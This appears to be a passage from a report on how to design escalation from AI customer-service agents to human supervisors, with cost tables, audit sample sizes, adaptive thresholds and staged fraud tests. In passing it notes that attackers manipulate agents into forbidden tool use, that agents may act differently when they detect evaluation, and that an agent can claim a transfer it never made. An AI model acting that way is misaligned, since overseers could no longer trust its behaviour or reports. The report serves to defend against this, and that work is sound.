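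A change of subject can also justify a transfer. Taobao's software made technical escalations when customers moved on to something the AI agent couldn't handle, and satisfaction held up well. In TACT-Bench, agents were easier to manipulate after an unrelated, legitimate request. If a conversation moves from a delivery question to a change of login details, an early transfer to a supervisor who restarts the identity check could help with both the AI agent's limits and the risk of manipulation.

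Software that detects anger can still be used to prompt the agent to stop suggesting solutions that have already failed, or to transfer an upset customer to a supervisor who is good at explaining refusals. The customer's anger then affects how soon a person replies, but not the evidence required for a refund.

When the facts are in dispute, the supervisor should be able to ask the customer a question or two, even after a warm transfer. The supervisor could read the records and earlier messages first, then ask again only about the disputed fact, such as when the customer last saw the gift card. Answering one question again burdens the customer much less than starting over.

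A company could test the value of earlier transfers with an experiment. When its software first detects a problem, it could randomly choose between transferring the customer immediately and letting the AI agent continue for a few more exchanges. This would avoid the main weakness of the matched comparison on Taobao, because chats in both groups would have reached the same point before the choice was made. To find out whether early transfers also help attackers, the company would have to investigate a random sample of granted and refused requests in each group. It should leave account recovery out of the test, because an attacker could take over someone's account during a few extra exchanges with a manipulable agent.

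## Setting thresholds, staffing and checks together: a worked design

A stricter escalation rule needs more supervisors, and more supervisors are worth paying for only if they judge better than the AI agent. A company therefore has to price the rule, the staffing and the checks together. The illustrative desk in this example receives 100 contested requests an hour:

- Eighty are disputes over refunds of $200, of which eight (10%) are illegitimate.
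- Twenty are account recoveries, of which one (5%) comes from an impostor who would cause a loss of $5,000.

The agent grants 40% of illegitimate requests and refuses 5% of honest ones. For supervisors, these rates are 10% and 2%. A supervisor costs $30 an hour and takes six minutes per request. A wrongful refusal costs $80, and each minute a customer waits costs $0.50.

### Three ways to run the desk

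If the agent decides everything, the hourly losses are:

- false refunds: 8 × 0.4 × $200 = $640
- stolen accounts: 1 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,000
- wrongful refusals: 91 honest customers × 0.05 × $80 = $364

The total is $3,004, and one impostor an hour accounts for two thirds of it.

If 12 supervisors decide everything, losses from false refunds fall to $160 an hour, from stolen accounts to $500 and from wrongful refusals to $146. Wages add $360. Under the Erlang C formula, customers wait a combined 135 minutes each hour, which costs $67 and brings the hourly total to $1,233.

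The third design sends supervisors all 20 recoveries and the more doubtful half of the refund requests. If that half contains six of the eight illegitimate refund requests, supervisors grant 0.6 false refunds an hour and the agent grants 0.8, for a loss of $280 an hour. The agent wrongly refuses 1.9 of its 38 honest customers an hour, and supervisors refuse about 1.1 of their 53, which costs another $237. Handling 60 requests an hour occupies six supervisors on average, so eight are enough.

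| Hourly cost | Agent decides everything | 12 supervisors decide everything | 8 supervisors decide recoveries and doubtful refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds | $640 | $160 | $280 |
| Stolen accounts | $2,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Wrongful refusals | $364 | $146 | $237 |
| Wages | – | $360 | $240 |
| Waiting | – | $67 | $32 |
| **Total** | **$3,004** | **$1,233** | **$1,289** |

Most of the saving comes from the recoveries. Three supervisors who handled only those would bring the total down to about $1,575.

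The two designs on the right differ by only $56 because p in the safe-looking half of the refunds is 2/40, or 0.05, the lower edge of the escalation band when asking costs $10. A manager who knows these inputs only roughly can't tell which of the two is cheaper.

### Where the ranking changes

Each row of the table changes one input and holds the others fixed, including the number of supervisors. Once the input passes the value in the right-hand column, the selective design is cheaper than sending everything to supervisors.

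| Input | Starting value | Value at which the two designs cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Illegitimate refunds that fall in the doubtful half | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Size of a refund | $200 | $107 |
| Share of refund requests that are illegitimate | 10% | 5% |
| Supervisor's hourly cost | $30 | $44 |
| Illegitimate requests the agent grants | 40% | 26% |
| Bogus escalations an hour | 0 | 10 |

The agent's error rate matters most. Below about 12%, letting the agent decide everything is the cheapest of the three designs, because supervisors who grant 10% are then hardly more accurate than the agent and add to the cost. In TACT-Bench, attackers got agents to use a forbidden tool in 6% to 23% of conversations, a range that includes 12%. But the policy there explicitly forbade what the attackers wanted, and an agent would probably do worse when the dispute is about whether a gift card is lost.

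Supervisors' accuracy has a break-even point too. If they granted more than about 37% of illegitimate requests, sending them everything would cost more than leaving everything to the agent. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating a break-even point whenever nobody has measured the human reviewers' accuracy. The company then knows how accurate its supervisors must be for the design to work.

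How well the agent sorts requests can matter as much as how often it is right. Chatrath and colleagues gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%, but to reach a combined accuracy of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a human to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Humans reviewed the answers with the lowest stated confidence, so a model needed less review if it was least confident when it was wrong. For the refund desk, the equivalent is how many of the eight illegitimate requests the agent puts in the doubtful half, and each additional one saves about $58 an hour.

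### Adding verification

Suppose supervisors can verify requests independently, and this cuts the rate at which they wrongly grant recoveries from 10% to 1%. That saves 0.09 × $5,000 = $450 an hour in either design with supervisors. The same design remains cheaper, but the saving is eight times the difference in cost between the two.

The check takes three minutes per recovery, so the desk needs one more supervisor, and the combined cost of wages and waiting rises by about $40. The remaining saving of $410 would justify the check even if it turned away another 27% of honest account owners, provided each refusal cost only $80. If losing access to an account costs its owner $500, that limit falls to about 4%. A company should therefore measure how many honest owners fail the check before making it compulsory.

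### A flood of bogus requests

Attackers now send 15 bogus escalations an hour, none of which succeeds. If 12 supervisors decide every escalation, the cost of waiting rises from $67 to $579. Adding two supervisors costs $60 and lowers the cost of waiting to $53.

The selective design costs less if the company can't add staff. Its waiting cost rises by about $331, bringing its total to roughly $1,620, compared with $1,745 for the other design. With two more supervisors in each, the other design is again cheaper, at $1,279 compared with $1,344. The better design therefore depends on how quickly the company can bring in trained people. A short flood would cost less than these figures.

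### An agent that can grant but not refuse

The selective design is easy to improve. In the half of refund requests that look safe, the agent refuses 1.9 honest customers and 1.2 cheats an hour, so about 60% of the people it refuses are honest.

Sending these three refusals an hour to the same eight supervisors saves $149 in wrongful refusals. It adds $24 in false refunds, because supervisors let one cheat in ten through, and about $16 in waiting costs. The total falls to $1,180, lower than for any of the three original designs. Some of this work would reach supervisors anyway, since refused customers often ask for a human.

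With verification for recoveries and a ninth supervisor, the total is about $770. Wages and waiting make up about 43% of that, and false refunds about 40%.

### Learning only from reviewed cases

A real company doesn't know that eight of its 80 refund requests are illegitimate. It learns whether a request is legitimate only if someone investigates, and its escalation rule determines which requests are investigated. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a paper on predicting recovery from brain injury, explains that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample, so a model's score on them can be misleading.

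At the illustrative desk, supervisors see 40 refund requests an hour, of which 15% are illegitimate. Another 40 look safe and don't reach them, and 5% of those are illegitimate. The company would overestimate fraud if it applied the 15% rate to all requests. If it counted only proven fraud, it would assume that the safe-looking requests contained none and miss $160 an hour in false refunds.

Treating supervisors' decisions as the truth also hides errors. Each hour, supervisors would refuse 5.4 of the six illegitimate refunds they see and about 0.7 of the 34 honest ones. Their records would therefore show 6.1 illegitimate requests, almost exactly the right number, despite mistakes worth about $174.

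The remedy is to review some automatic decisions at random. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that investigating flagged cases reveals false alarms, while sampling unflagged cases reveals misses. It adds that the unflagged sample must not consist only of easy cases. The company's software should therefore draw the sample, because a busy supervisor would be tempted to pick quick cases.

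If the company investigates one in 20 automatic grants, each wrongful grant it finds must count as 20, to represent the similar cases that nobody audited. Over a quarter of 520 working hours, the selective design would wrongly grant about 416 refunds without human review. The sample would contain about 21 of them, giving an estimate of 420 with a margin of error of roughly 180. This is too imprecise for the accounts, but good enough to show that the safe-looking half contains some fraud.

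The company also has to decide when to do these reviews. Lykouris and Weng argue that having a separate team for random reviews wastes capacity when arrivals fluctuate. In the version of their method that learns as it goes, at most one case at a time waits for a review meant mainly for learning, and that case goes to the front of the queue. A refund desk can be less strict, selecting audit cases from every hour of the day and reviewing them during quiet hours.

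### A threshold that corrects itself

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same kind of sample to adjust the escalation threshold automatically. The company chooses α, the share of the agent's errors that may escape review. The agent gives each decision a confidence score between 0 and 1. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold, and a random share γ of the rest. The threshold moves whenever a review finds an error:

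- If the error was below the threshold, the threshold falls by ηα.
- If a random check found it, the threshold rises by η(1 − γ − α)/γ.

The step size η determines how fast the rule reacts. With α = 0.10, γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an error found by a random check raises the threshold by 0.17, and any other error lowers it by 0.001. The difference is large partly because each randomly found error represents 20 errors.

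Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ)/n,

where n is the expected number of errors the agent makes. In this example, the gap is at most 120/n, or four percentage points after 3,000 errors. The agent makes 6.8 errors an hour on the desk's refunds, so this would take about 11 weeks of 40 hours.

The proof holds however bad the confidence scores are, though bad scores lead to more reviews. It also holds when later cases depend on past reviews, as they do when attackers adapt. In one test on answers to harmful requests, including some written to fool automated judges, two of the three methods let through slightly more errors than the target.

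The method has two problems when applied to contested requests. It assumes that the reviewer is always right, but this desk's supervisors grant one in ten illegitimate requests. It also treats all errors equally, so a stolen account counts the same as an honest customer's refused refund. The company should therefore set separate thresholds for refunds and account recoveries, if it lets the agent decide any recoveries. The guarantee above is weak when errors are rare. For that case, Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant that instead limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions.

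### How many cases to audit

If 1% of automatic grants are wrongful, the chance that a random sample of n grants contains at least one wrongful grant is 1 − 0.99^n. This chance reaches 95% at n = 299 and 99% at n = 459.

High error rates are much easier to detect than low ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes auditing whether people understand the work that AI does for them, calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of cases fail. A company that used 17 audits to look for a 1% failure rate would find no failures about five times out of six.

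Investigators also miss some wrongful grants, and if they recognise only 90%, the sample for 95% confidence has to grow from 299 to 332 cases. Measuring the problem takes more cases than detecting it, and the company would need about 1,500 to estimate a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

In the selective design, the agent grants about 37 refunds an hour on its own. Auditing 5% of them yields 299 cases in about four weeks and 1,500 in about 20. If a thorough investigation takes half an hour, the first 299 cost about $4,500 in wages. The audit pays for itself if it leads to a change that saves the company $28 an hour over the following four weeks.

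These sample sizes assume that cases are independent. Ten false claims from one fraudster's linked accounts are closer to one observation than to ten, so Chatrath and colleagues advise calculating the statistics by customer or account when cases cluster like this.

A company can get more from each audit by auditing likely errors more often and then giving them less weight in the estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, do this within groups of similar cases. They tested the method on an image classifier that was wrong 0.99% of the time. With 100 audited cases, the average squared error of the method's estimates was about a ninth of that from plain random sampling. The gain was much smaller on most other datasets, and on some a simpler method did better.

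Attackers make this method riskier, because it audits the safest-looking cases least, and a successful attacker's request is likely to be among them. If the company investigates only one in 500 of those cases, it will probably miss the attack for months, and a single discovery would then count as 500 and distort the estimate. Every automatic grant should have a minimum chance of an audit, perhaps one in 50, whatever its score.

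### Staged requests through the whole desk

Audits can't measure how the desk would respond to an attack nobody has tried yet, so the company can send in testers who pose as invented customers and make false claims. Each test request has to go all the way through the human tier, because a check that works on its own may be useless if the next person can override it.

The US Government Accountability Office runs such tests on the federal marketplace for subsidised health insurance. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, described the early results to Congress. In October 2024, investigators applied for coverage for four fictitious people. Insurance brokers handled two of the applications, and the software correctly flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified. The brokers then phoned the marketplace's call centre, which helped them submit the applications with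 the invalid numbers.

A test of the software alone would have recorded two successes, but all four invented people received coverage, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. The marketplace confirmed one applicant's income based on documents that nobody had sent. Of 20 invented applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September. The missing control was a rule requiring evidence before the call centre could proceed with an unverified number. Bagdoyan cautions that the results are illustrative and don't show how common fraud is.

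A company should run its tests on accounts created for the purpose, so no real customer is at risk. Some invented customers should be honest people with awkward problems, such as a lost phone, because otherwise a desk could pass by refusing everyone. The tests should also cover busy hours, when supervisors may judge differently, and record which stage stopped each false claim.

About 140 staged attempts are enough to measure a wrongful-grant rate of 10% to within five percentage points. To be 95% confident that verification has brought the rate for recoveries below 1%, the company would need 299 attempts with no wrongful grants. Running three a day would take about 100 working days and add almost nothing to the queue.

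Testers have to vary their stories. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an AI agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being evaluated, and supervisors who learn to recognise the test accounts will do the same. A company should also check that the case arrived in a supervisor's queue, because a transcript may show only that the agent announced a transfer. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), the AI judge that scores conversations accepts such an announcement as a transfer if the agent had no tool for making one.

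### What to measure

**Loss per attempt** is the average amount an attacker gains from each attempt. For a false refund, it is $80 if the agent decides everything, $20 if supervisors do, and $35 in the selective design. For an account recovery, the figures are $2,000, $500 and $500, and verification lowers both $500 figures to $50. Staged requests are the best way to measure it, because a company never learns how many real attempts it failed to notice. A high loss per attempt is also an early warning that the cost table may be wrong, because the table holds the number of attackers constant and a desk that pays out $2,000 per attempt will attract more of them.

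**Missed and unneeded escalations** have to be reported together. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigated 60 cases and its escalation rule sent two to a human. Both were real errors, so neither escalation was unneeded, but 19 of the 58 cases the agent kept were also wrong. By contrast, *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for an agent that directs customers to the right help, so over 90% of its handoffs were appropriate and it made over 90% of the handoffs it should have.

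Such a target would be a mistake for the refund desk. Of the 40 refund requests that the selective design escalates each hour, the agent would have decided about 36 correctly. About 90% of the escalations are therefore unneeded, but the 40 together prevent errors that would cost about $440 an hour. The company should weigh each miss and each unneeded escalation by its cost rather than aim for a percentage.

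**The 95th-percentile wait** is the wait that only one customer in 20 exceeds. With 12 supervisors and 100 requests an hour, the average wait is 81 seconds, but the 95th percentile is 6.6 minutes. During the flood it rises to about 34 minutes, and with two more supervisors it falls to five minutes. Customers who gave up need to be counted separately.

**Repeat contacts** show which problems the desk left unsolved. Wang and colleagues reported them separately for each kind of escalation, and a desk that faces attackers should also separate those that follow a grant from those that follow a refusal. The desk can find wrongful refusals with little work by investigating a sample of the customers who return after being refused.

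Language models can score some of these measures from transcripts. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated scores agreed with human ones in 76% to 92% of cases on objective criteria, but only about 60% on empathy and frustration. *SCOPE* found that strong reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts when they judged the same case again. People should therefore check a sample of the scores, especially before the company compares one month with another.

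Before relying on a new escalation rule, the company should test it on cases it didn't use to choose the rule. Chatrath and colleagues fix the rule first and accept it only if the lower end of the margin of error meets the target. If the company then adjusts the rule, it needs to test the new version on new cases.

Changing the model calls for the same procedure, even within one product family. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models escalated half the time at a stated accuracy of 56%, and the larger one at 81%. If the desk switched from one to the other, its old figures for the agent's errors and for how many illegitimate requests fall in the doubtful half would no longer apply.
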